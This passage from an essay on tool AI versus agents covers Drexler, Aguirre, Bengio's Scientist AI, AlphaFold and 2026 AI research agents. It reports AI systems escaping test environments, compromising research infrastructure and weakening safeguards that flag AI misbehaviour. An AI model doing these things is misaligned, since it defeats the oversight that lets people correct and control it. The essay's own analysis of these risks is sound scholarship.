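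Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, explains why he thinks AI can be powerful without having goals of its own. Natural selection works on whole organisms, and those that fail to preserve themselves leave no descendants. Training adjusts a model's parameters and keeps whatever reduces the loss, whether or not the model survives. He compares AI systems to dairy cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to look after them. He expects AI, by default, to apply its intelligence only when asked. He allows for exceptions, because models learn from text by people who wanted power and survival, and because some training methods and commercial pressures favour goal-seeking. But he thinks developers can deal with these causes one at a time.

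This argument fits AlphaFold well, since AlphaFold's loss function concerned the positions of atoms. It is weaker for systems that developers train to finish long tasks. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online resource for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. They mention o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Nobody had selected o1 for survival, so the case doesn't contradict Drexler's account of evolution. But training can directly reward getting a task done despite an obstacle, which is wanting in the behaviourist sense.

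A sceptic could also object that the difficulty in Drexler's scheme lies entirely in the second step. A model that can write a good plan for curing cancer must foresee obstacles and find ways around them. If having that ability means having goals, calling the model a planning service won't remove them. Drexler answers that people would see the plans before anyone acted on them, and that independent models would look for faults.

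*Tools want to become agents* describes a problem that would arise even with an honest planner. Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan using the resources they control. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be the best one they have. The best plan could therefore be to let the AI run the project. The person could refuse, but they would be rejecting the plan the system rated highest.

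### Tools, and people who decide

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should not build AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He thinks the danger comes from having all three properties in one system. Plenty of existing AI has just one. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is extremely capable at Go. He thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management.

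In the essay's chapter *Engineering the future*, he proposes that people make the important decisions. The makers of any system that acts by itself would have to guarantee its limits, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers could also combine several tools into something both general and powerful, as long as people could follow what the parts were doing together. He says we don't need an AI nuclear physicist to improve nuclear physics, because we already have nuclear physicists.

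AlphaFold supports Aguirre's argument. He notes that training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. So at least one superhuman scientific tool needed far less computation than the largest general models. But he admits that the three properties are hard to separate, and that a very general and capable system might be easy to make autonomous.

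### An AI that only estimates probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives AI a smaller role than Drexler does. The paper is a research plan for a "Scientist AI", from a project led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The system's world model would generate theories to explain a set of observations, and its inference machine would give the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true.

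They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals. A Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but its only action would be to report a probability, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one state of the world to another. They illustrate this with classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. A classifier that learns to report accurate probabilities has no goal, but it gains a preference if somebody makes it count one category twice as heavily as the other.

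A forecast can also influence what it predicts. If an AI predicts that a candidate will lose an election, some of her supporters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or can't affect anything.

They also think that such a system could help people design experiments. One standard method is to calculate how much each experiment would be expected to tell us. Suppose that a drug isn't working, and that two explanations are equally likely. Either it never gets into the cells, or it gets in and has no effect. One possible experiment is to look for the drug inside the cells. The Scientist AI puts the chance of finding it there at 10 per cent under the first explanation and 90 per cent under the second. The expected gain in information is

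$$H(0.5) - H(0.9) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures the uncertainty about a result that has probability $p$. Another experiment might have a 20 per cent chance of a positive result under either explanation. It would gain 0 bits, because no result could help us decide between them.

Choosing an experiment this way is planning, as Yudkowsky told Ngo, but the powerful component only supplies the predictions. The preference here is one line of arithmetic that people wrote and can read, and a scientist can ignore the ranking if the top-ranked experiment is dangerous or cruel.

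Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. They would use a second copy as a guardrail that estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm and blocks it if the probability is above some threshold. They add that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements.

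### Would agents win anyway?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents whatever their makers intend. Part of his argument is that customers want to reach a destination, and directions are only a substitute. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of those decisions unless its owners remove the overseer.

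The human may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

The commercial part of the prediction has largely come true. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. This shows that a safer design won't win just by being useful, although tools still have value, since people still use maps.

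Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose we want to know the temperature at which a protein unfolds, to within a thousandth of the possible range. We need about 1,000 measurements if we fix the temperatures in advance, but only ten if we choose each temperature after seeing the last result, because each measurement then halves the remaining range and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Similarly, AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that people never had.

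The retraining experiments on AlphaFold's design support him to some extent. Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity, so an AI that chose its own proteins might have needed far fewer structures. But choosing was only a small part of the work. The Protein Structure Initiative picked its targets deliberately and ran efficiently, yet *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected became structures in the archive. An AI would have had the same trouble with proteins that would not crystallise.

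Gwern also defines agency very broadly, counting even a network's attention as a kind of action. By that standard AlphaFold is already partly an agent. He may be right that systems learn better when they control their own computation, but that is very different from steering events in the world. A short program can halve the temperature range without giving anyone reason to worry about its goals.

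He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This is true if training is unlimited. When training is limited, teaching a system to act leaves less training for teaching it to predict. Most of a modern system's ability may come from learning to predict a fixed collection of data, with fairly little added by training it to act. In that case people could get much of the ability without building an agent, though turning the system into one would also be easy.

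### How much speed do people cost?

Barnett and Gillen object mainly to the loss of speed. In a large project, an AI will keep needing facts and skills it doesn't have. If people direct its learning, they have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, whereas an AI directing its own learning finds those gaps by getting stuck. People must also follow it through every failed line of research. Some skills, such as mathematics for many students, only look useful after they have been learned. Barnett and Gillen accept that a human in the loop is fine for some tasks, but they think it would rule out the thirtyfold acceleration of research they have in mind.

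The limit of $1/h$ on the speed-up, where $h$ is the share of the work that people still do at their old pace, applies even if machines do the rest instantly. If machines do it $k$ times faster, the project takes $h + (1-h)/k$ of its old time, so the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}} < \frac{1}{h}.$$

Faster machines can shrink only the second term in the denominator.

An imaginary drug programme takes ten years and spends six months of that, or 5 per cent, on protein structures. If AlphaFold makes that part ten times faster, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of 1.047 and finishes about five and a half months early. If AlphaFold makes it instantaneous, the factor is 1.053, which saves only about 18 more days.

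| Share of the work at the old pace | Greatest possible speed-up | Ten-year programme takes at least |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year |
| 3.3% | 30 | 4 months |

In the thirtyfold case, people would have four months in total to read proposals, choose between experiments and notice what had gone wrong. Barnett and Gillen think an AI able to do the other 97 per cent of the work could very likely do effectively all of it.

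The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if people keep working at the old pace, and tools can make them faster. If machines did half of a project instantly and helped people do the other half three times as fast, the project would go six times as fast, with people still making the decisions. Tools can also help more projects succeed. Suppose one drug programme in ten succeeds, and better structures raise this to two in ten by helping chemists avoid bad candidates. A company would get twice as many drugs from the same number of programmes, even if each took as long as before.

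Some of the delay doesn't come from people, either. Suppose that six of the ten years are spent waiting for results from patients, three on laboratory work and computing, and one on human decisions. If machines do the three years' work instantly, the programme takes seven years with people deciding and six without them. Removing the people makes it only 1.17 times as fast, and a thirtyfold gain is impossible either way unless somebody finds a replacement for the trials. In mathematics or software, where there is much less waiting, the same year of human decisions would be the main delay. So Barnett and Gillen's objection is strongest where machines can check their work quickly, and weaker in medicine, where many people hope to use tool AI.

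### Can people train a narrow skill by itself?

Aguirre's plan relies partly on narrow systems. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether a network can always learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone.

They used an artificial task about parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each example had 64 digits, plus four switches that each selected a different group of four digits to count. With one switch on, the network had to give the parity of that group. The narrow skill was the combined task, in which all four switches were on and the network had to give the parity of all 16 selected digits together.

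They trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined task, most of them in the first 200 million. They trained another 40 only on the combined task, again with up to 2 billion examples, and none of those learned it.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 right digits still does no better than guessing, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that the network is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that also trains on the simple tasks can find each group of four separately and then combine the results.

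Michaud and colleagues call the parity task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaFold is another counterexample because it learned only from proteins, though even it did worse on some difficult ones when it wasn't also trained to fill in hidden entries in sequence alignments. Nobody knows how many valuable skills need broad training, as the parity task does.

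If a skill does need broad training, developers could build a general model and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this with a language model, keeping its ability to predict Python code. Removing parts of the network and then briefly retraining it took less data than training a small network from scratch. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the skill was spread throughout the network. They didn't check whether the smaller models had lost their other skills. This route also has a drawback for Aguirre, because somebody has to build the general model first.

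Their result is about breadth, though, which is different from having goals. A model can know about Roman history, cooking and computer code without trying to achieve anything. Drexler's scheme allows broad models in every role, so their result isn't a problem for it.

### What biologists did with AlphaFold

Five years of research with AlphaFold give some evidence of how people use a powerful component that has no goals. AlphaFold could have led researchers to study unfamiliar proteins, by giving them a place to start, or to stay with familiar ones, where its predictions tend to be better.

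Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 experimental structures in the PDB. They grouped similar proteins and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year before. The novel share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold 2 came out in 2021, when the decline stopped. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied, about what three and a half years without the decline would produce. So research shifted towards less-studied proteins relative to the earlier trend, but the novel share didn't clearly rise.

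The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold and proteins whose structures it predicted confidently. Sun and colleagues also looked at 248,191 later papers that used knowledge of protein structures. The share of these papers about neglected human genes had also been falling, and it levelled off after 2021.

Mohnen and Gans came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They followed 530,495 proteins and compared those AlphaFold predicted well with those it predicted badly, before and after its release. For a protein it predicted confidently from end to end, deposits of new structures rose by 41 per cent. Deposits for proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 per cent, while first structures didn't increase. Biologists produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer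 of proteins from new families or with new folds.

Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with a projection of its past trend, so anything else that changed around 2021 could affect their result. They found no similar change among papers that didn't cite AlphaFold, which is some evidence that AlphaFold was responsible, but biologists working on unfamiliar proteins may have had more reason to use and cite it. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins within the same years, which better isolates AlphaFold's effect. However, their method cancels out anything that affected all proteins equally, so they could miss a general increase in biologists' willingness to try something new. Mohnen and Gans have the stronger design for testing whether AlphaFold itself drew experiments towards unexplored proteins, but the disagreement between the studies is still open.

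Biologists went on doing experiments, and AlphaFold's predictions influenced which ones they did. This influence didn't require AlphaFold to have goals. People supplied the goals, as the proposals for tool AI require, but they chose them partly according to what the tool made easy.

Mohnen and Gans also point out that a structure from a remote family of proteins might be especially useful for training the next AlphaFold, but the laboratory that measures it gets little of that benefit, so no single laboratory has a reason to consider it. Somebody has to notice which structures are missing and pay to have them measured, as the Protein Structure Initiative did. If that remains a human job, tools like AlphaFold will continue to need human planning after their release.

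### Enough for what?

Aguirre thinks tools can give people almost everything they want from AI. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost." He accepts the delay because most people could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a disaster might be permanent. But for some people, the cure would come too late. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how long it is and how likely the disaster is, and we can learn little about either from AlphaFold's success.

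For a company, tools are enough only if they let it keep up with rivals that use agents. A drug company might survive being a seventh slower, but a trading firm probably wouldn't. So tools could be good enough for patients and still disappear from the market, unless governments restrict agents.

If other people build dangerous agents, tools might also have to protect us from them. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. To serve as a guardrail, a system without goals would have to keep pace with the best agents, and being useful, or even superhuman at one task, wouldn't be enough. If Gwern is right about how agents learn, such a system will fall behind.

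## What happens when machines take over the human parts?

People chose AlphaFold's problem, gathered its data, decided what would count as a good answer and noticed when a design had failed. Since 2025, AI systems have begun to do some of this work. They provide a test of the prediction that the work will suffer unless whatever replaces the human planners also plans.

Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) quotes Jonah Cool of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on how such systems differ from AlphaFold. He called AlphaFold's achievement incredible, but said Anthropic was trying to do something else, "working with teams across the scientific process".

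Several recent systems take over parts of the human work. Google has built AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs, and Co-Scientist, which proposes and ranks hypotheses. OpenAI's researchers hand parts of their work to agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps and react to what happens. Anthropic has had Claude design proteins and search DNA for unknown enzymes. The table shows who does each part of the work. An evaluator is any procedure that scores candidate answers, such as a loss function, a laboratory test or a program that checks proofs.

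| System | Chooses the problem | Supplies the data | Writes the evaluator | Designs the method | Runs the search | Interprets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | People | People | People | People | Gradient descent | People |
| AlphaEvolve | People | People | Usually people | People, then a language model | A fixed loop | People |
| Co-Scientist | People | People, through published research | People set the goal, agents judge | Agents suggest experiments | Agents, in a scripted order | People |
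| OpenAI's research agents | People | People and agents | Mostly people | People, with some ideas from agents | Agents, often with help | People, using agents' analyses |
| Claude designing proteins | People | People | People, through folding models and laboratory tests | Claude, using existing tools | Claude | People |
| Claude searching for enzymes | People, though how narrowly is disputed | People | Agents pick candidates, people test them | Disputed | About 950 agents | Agents and people |

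People still choose the problem in every row, at least in outline. Machines have mostly taken over designing the method and running the search.

A machine can take over a job without planning, as BACON did when it searched for formulas. It is more likely to be planning if it finds ways past obstacles that nobody prepared it for. But the planning thesis says that a system must plan, and planning was optional if the system's builders could have used a component without goals instead.

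### AlphaEvolve and the fixed loop

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. A language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The computer runs the new versions, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best ones that work correctly join the collection.

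*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that mimics natural selection, in which the language model mutates programs and the evaluator determines which are fit.

Suppose we want to place five points in a square with sides of length 1, so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The evaluator measures the smallest distance between any two points. The first program spaces them evenly along a diagonal and scores 0.354. The language model then writes a version that puts four points in the corners and the fifth halfway along one side, which scores 0.5. Another version moves the fifth point to the centre and scores 0.707. That is the best possible score, but the loop cannot detect this, so it continues until somebody stops it.

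Suppose whoever wrote the evaluator forgot to check that the points lie inside the square. A program that puts them a mile apart would get an enormous score, and the loop would keep it. A person who looked at the answer would see the mistake immediately, but the loop can't detect it because its only information about what people want is in the evaluator.

Real problems have less obvious gaps. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked for many months to discover the "hidden constraints and reward landscapes" that led the system to valid solutions. They changed their instructions based on what they expected the system to do with them. This is consequentialist cognition, the same kind of work DeepMind's researchers did when they designed AlphaFold's loss function.

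The loop itself can recover from some setbacks. If a new program crashes, the system discards it and tries another. It can also get past some dead ends, because it keeps some lower-scoring programs that may lead to better ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, describes two ways to preserve this variety. One is to evolve several populations of programs separately. The other is to keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

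AlphaEvolve's loop sometimes keeps a poor program, which resembles DeepMind's decision to rebuild AlphaFold. But DeepMind's team expected the new design to do better eventually, whereas the loop follows a general rule about variety without predicting where the program will lead. The loop also can't detect when the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

AlphaEvolve's builders used a component without goals to run the search. The language model is harder to classify because it may work out which change to a program would raise the score, which would be planning within a small domain. Something simpler could replace the model, since programmers have evolved code through random changes for decades, but most random changes break a program.

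How much this matters depends on how long each test takes. Suppose one in 20 of the language model's changes helps, compared with one in 20,000 random changes. If each test takes a second, random changes produce an improvement about every five and a half hours, which is slow but possible. If each test takes a day in a laboratory, they produce one about every 55 years, while the language model produces one every 20 days.

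### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Biology has few tests that can evaluate an idea in a second. Google built Co-Scientist to suggest which hypotheses are worth testing. A scientist starts by giving it a research goal in ordinary language.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper about what people may fairly claim for such systems, describes Co-Scientist as several agents based on Google's Gemini model. The pseudocode in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) shows how the agents divide the work. A generation agent writes hypotheses, a reflection agent reviews them, and a ranking agent enters them in a tournament. When the hypotheses stop improving, an evolution agent combines the leading ones to make new hypotheses. At the end, the scientist receives a report.

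The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that $A$ wins a match is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A hypothesis rated 1,200 has a 24 per cent chance of beating one rated 1,400. If a single match can change a rating by at most 32 points, the lower-rated hypothesis gains $32 \times (1 - 0.24)$, or about 24 points, by winning. It would gain only 16 points for beating an equal opponent.

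The agents decide which hypothesis wins each match by comparing the arguments for the two. A high rating therefore reflects how language models assess the arguments, whereas AlphaEvolve's score comes from running the program. The test that matters is still an experiment that people carry out. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that researchers tested some of Co-Scientist's candidate drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia on cells in the laboratory. It concludes that the evidence supports the limited claim that, in settings guided by experts, the system produced candidates that did well in laboratory tests.

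Another test concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed an explanation that a laboratory had already found but not yet published. The result is impressive because the system could not have looked up the paper. But people who already know the answer to a question can ask it well, because they know which facts are relevant and that an answer exists. Finding this out can take up much of a research project.

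When Co-Scientist's hypotheses stop improving, it starts combining them, because its programmers foresaw that obstacle and scripted a response. If a candidate drug fails in the laboratory, though, the scientist has to decide whether to try a higher dose, pick another candidate or drop the idea. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, takes over some of this work. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, it suggests experiments, interprets the results and updates its hypotheses. A system that does this well is responding to unexpected results, which Co-Scientist leaves to people.

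A more passive component could do part of Co-Scientist's job. To find new uses for existing drugs, a network could score each of a few thousand approved drugs against a disease and return a list, much as AlphaFold returns a structure. But nobody has a list of possible explanations for how DNA spreads, so something has to write them before they can be scored. Writing a good explanation, or proposing a good experiment to test it, depends on working out what would happen if the explanation were right.

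Co-Scientist's agents may do a good deal of planning, but the system stops when it has delivered its report, and the scientist decides what to do next. This is close to the first half of Drexler's proposal, in which some models write plans, others criticise them and people choose among them.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's agents have taken over more of the practical work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the company's November 2026 estimates of how often the agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in.

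| Kind of task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement since March could come from choosing tasks that suited the agents better.

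The figures hint at how well agents recover from trouble. If an agent were equally likely to fail for good in any hour of work, and it completed 46 per cent of three-hour tasks, it should complete $0.46^2$, or 21 per cent, of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's figure for the longer tasks is 35 per cent. Agents may be fixing some of their own mistakes. Researchers may also pick long tasks more carefully, which would have the same effect.

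In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described in more detail how the company's researchers work with agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They also set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of the text was high-level planning. This measure probably understates the importance of planning, because decisions take few words to write down. "Abandon this design and start again" is six words, while the code for the new design may run to many thousands. DeepMind's most important decision about AlphaFold would hardly have shown up in such a count. OpenAI's statement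 that people still set the priorities is better evidence of who does the planning.

Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about for the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the main stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

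The agents' best-documented strength is troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The Rundown AI describes a similar case at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed a broken chain of programs, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

An agent that repairs a broken experiment has to guess what is wrong, try a fix, and try another if the first doesn't help. Barnett and Gillen associate this ability with hard tasks, and AlphaFold has nothing like it. While working on a task, such an agent wants something in the behaviourist sense.

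OpenAI's agents have also overcome obstacles that people set deliberately. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that runs programs in separate containers during training. For its latest models intended for release, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. EconoTimes reports that two internal coding agents later weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, and that California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments.

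Proponents of the planning thesis expected this combination, since broken software and safeguards are both obstacles to finishing a task. The incidents don't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, because an agent only trying to finish its assignment might do the same. But AlphaFold's makers never had this kind of problem with it. The problem appeared when companies began to give AI the job of dealing with obstacles.

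For some of these tasks, a simpler component might have been enough. A short program can monitor a training run and raise an alarm when the loss jumps, and the agents did best at monitoring. Repairing unfamiliar code is a better test of whether a simpler component is enough. A person could ask a passive model for one suggestion at a time, try each and report what happened, but the person would then be choosing each next step. When OpenAI wanted the person to do less, it used agents trained to finish tasks.

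This supports the claim that machines working without people must plan, but only modestly, because a company may choose agents for other reasons, such as convenience or because it sells them. People are also still part of the pipeline. According to The Rundown AI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. That is far short of the thirtyfold speed-up at which Barnett and Gillen think people could no longer direct the work.

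### Claude as the user of a folding model

In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent took over the role of the biologist who uses a system like AlphaFold. It had to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target protein, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that designing a binder from scratch has historically taken months per target.

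Anthropic gave Claude a long set of instructions, internet access and up to 12,500 hours of processor time over a 48-hour session, enough to run about 260 processors throughout. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach. It then ran existing open-source programs that design proteins and predict how they fold, and screened the results.

People chose the targets. Two of them, 15-PGDH and GDF-8, came from recent competitions. *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that Anthropic picked these two so that Claude could not rely on successful designs in its training data or on the internet. Anthropic also required Claude to check that its designs were original. These precautions serve the same purpose as CASP's use of unpublished structures.

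The folding programs, like AlphaFold, had no goals. Claude made the intermediate choices that a biologist would otherwise have made, such as where to attach the binder and which designs to keep. This fits the pipeline reply well, because the system that took over the person's choices could pursue a goal.

It doesn't show that such a system was necessary. Biologists could write a script that tries ten places on the target, generates 1,000 designs for each, predicts how all 10,000 fold and keeps those with the best scores. The script would carry on even if every design for one place looked hopeless, while an agent could abandon that place and spend the time on others. To measure how much this flexibility helps, Anthropic could give the script the same 12,500 hours and compare the binders in the laboratory. This would ablate the planner, which none of the experiments on AlphaFold could do.

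### Who steered the search for enzymes?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses. Biologists first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, and it later became the basis of gene editing. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the agents had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

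About 950 agents searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, and scientists then tested the CRISPR-like enzyme system they found (Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026)). That is an average of about 210 sequences per agent, or one every six minutes. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), one agent spotted the repeats by eye. As of early October, after the laboratory tests, nobody knew what the system did.

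Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same system, ART, for four years. The team had not published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude in its research for three years and had given it important results. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026) reports that Mestre's main question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his team's work.

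In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on what users typed, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those records. If this is correct, Mestre's results did not reach the agents through his conversations with Claude. His other suspicion, that Anthropic's own scientists steered the search, could still be true, because they could have done so without knowing about his work.

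"High-level direction" could be as broad as an instruction to look for unfamiliar families of proteins, which would leave almost everything to the agents, or as specific as an instruction to look for repeats beside a particular kind of enzyme in a particular group of viruses, which would leave them much less. In Yudkowsky's measure, picking one sequence out of 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits. If the scientists' few sentences of instruction had narrowed the field to 2,000 sequences, they would have supplied 6.6 of those bits, more than a third.

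The best evidence would be a complete record of what the scientists told the agents and when, including any earlier searches that found nothing. If people rewrote the instructions nine times before a search succeeded, they contributed much to its success. The record should also show how many candidates the agents proposed and who chose this one. If the agents flagged 300 oddities and a biologist saw that one was important, the biologist did much of the selecting.

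Anthropic could also ask biologists who had never heard of ART to each write general instructions, then have the agents repeat the search on the same sequences with each set. If most of the runs found the system, the original instructions cannot have mattered much. If only the original wording worked, Mestre's suspicion would look much stronger.

Reruns would not rule out leakage, since a model that had learned of Mestre's results would find the system every time. Outside auditors would have to search the training data for his team's unpublished sequences and descriptions. They could also check whether the two sets of results share mistakes or arbitrary choices, which would be hard to explain without copying. Describing the same enzymes would not be evidence of copying, because the enzymes exist in nature.

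Outsiders should do this work because both sides have an interest in the answer. *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that independent evaluators should check what companies say their agents have done.

Even if we knew exactly who steered the work, we might learn little about planning. Noticing that a stretch of DNA looks odd is perception, the ability that Chalmers and colleagues said BACON's makers had supplied. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many great discoveries began with a scientist noticing something strange. A person or an agent can do this without predicting where it will lead. The record would show planning if an agent had then chosen its next steps to find out what the repeats were for, or changed its approach when one analysis failed.

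A passive component could have found the repeats, since ordinary software can search DNA for repeated sequences. But it would return every repeat, including many that biologists already understand. Somebody or something would still have to decide which ones deserved attention, and the dispute is largely about who or what made that choice.

### Checkable answers and open-ended questions

Mathematics has fewer disputes of this kind, because people usually agree on the question beforehand and can check the answer. In 2026 AI solved several of the most famous open problems, all of which people had posed. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and a proof made with AI came in November 2026. In the same month OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape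 to another. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument.

A checker of this kind is an evaluator that people wrote once and can use for any problem. Without it, checking takes longer. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument that others depended on, and it revised fourteen more.

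Proving a famous theorem comes close to Barnett and Gillen's idea of a hard task, and nobody gave the AI the steps. Whether finding them required a planner is less clear, since Yudkowsky had conceded to Ngo that formal proof might not require one. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning with the October results. If such summaries are faithful, mathematicians could check them for signs of planning, such as intermediate goals and approaches the model dropped when they stopped producing progress.

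In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the machines can do.

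The complaints about research judgment at OpenAI fit this picture, since nobody can quickly check whether an idea was worth pursuing. The company's success rates fit it less well. Agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved code for serving a model, even though engineers can easily test whether such code runs and how fast it is.

AI may do worse at open-ended tasks because developers train models by rewarding good answers, and open-ended tasks don't supply a reliable reward. This is simpler than the explanation a defender of the pipeline reply might give, which is that these tasks need more planning and people still plan better. If the simpler explanation is right, the models might lag even on open-ended tasks that need hardly any planning.

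Comparing tasks that mainly need planning with tasks that mainly need hard-to-check judgment would help show which AI finds harder. A long proof needs many steps towards a distant result, but software can check it. Judging which of two research proposals is more promising may take only a few minutes, but nobody can check the answer until years later. If planning were the main difficulty, AI should find the proof harder. The evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite, because AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, while researchers still complain about its judgment. People may now contribute to these pipelines less by planning than by judging which results are worth having.
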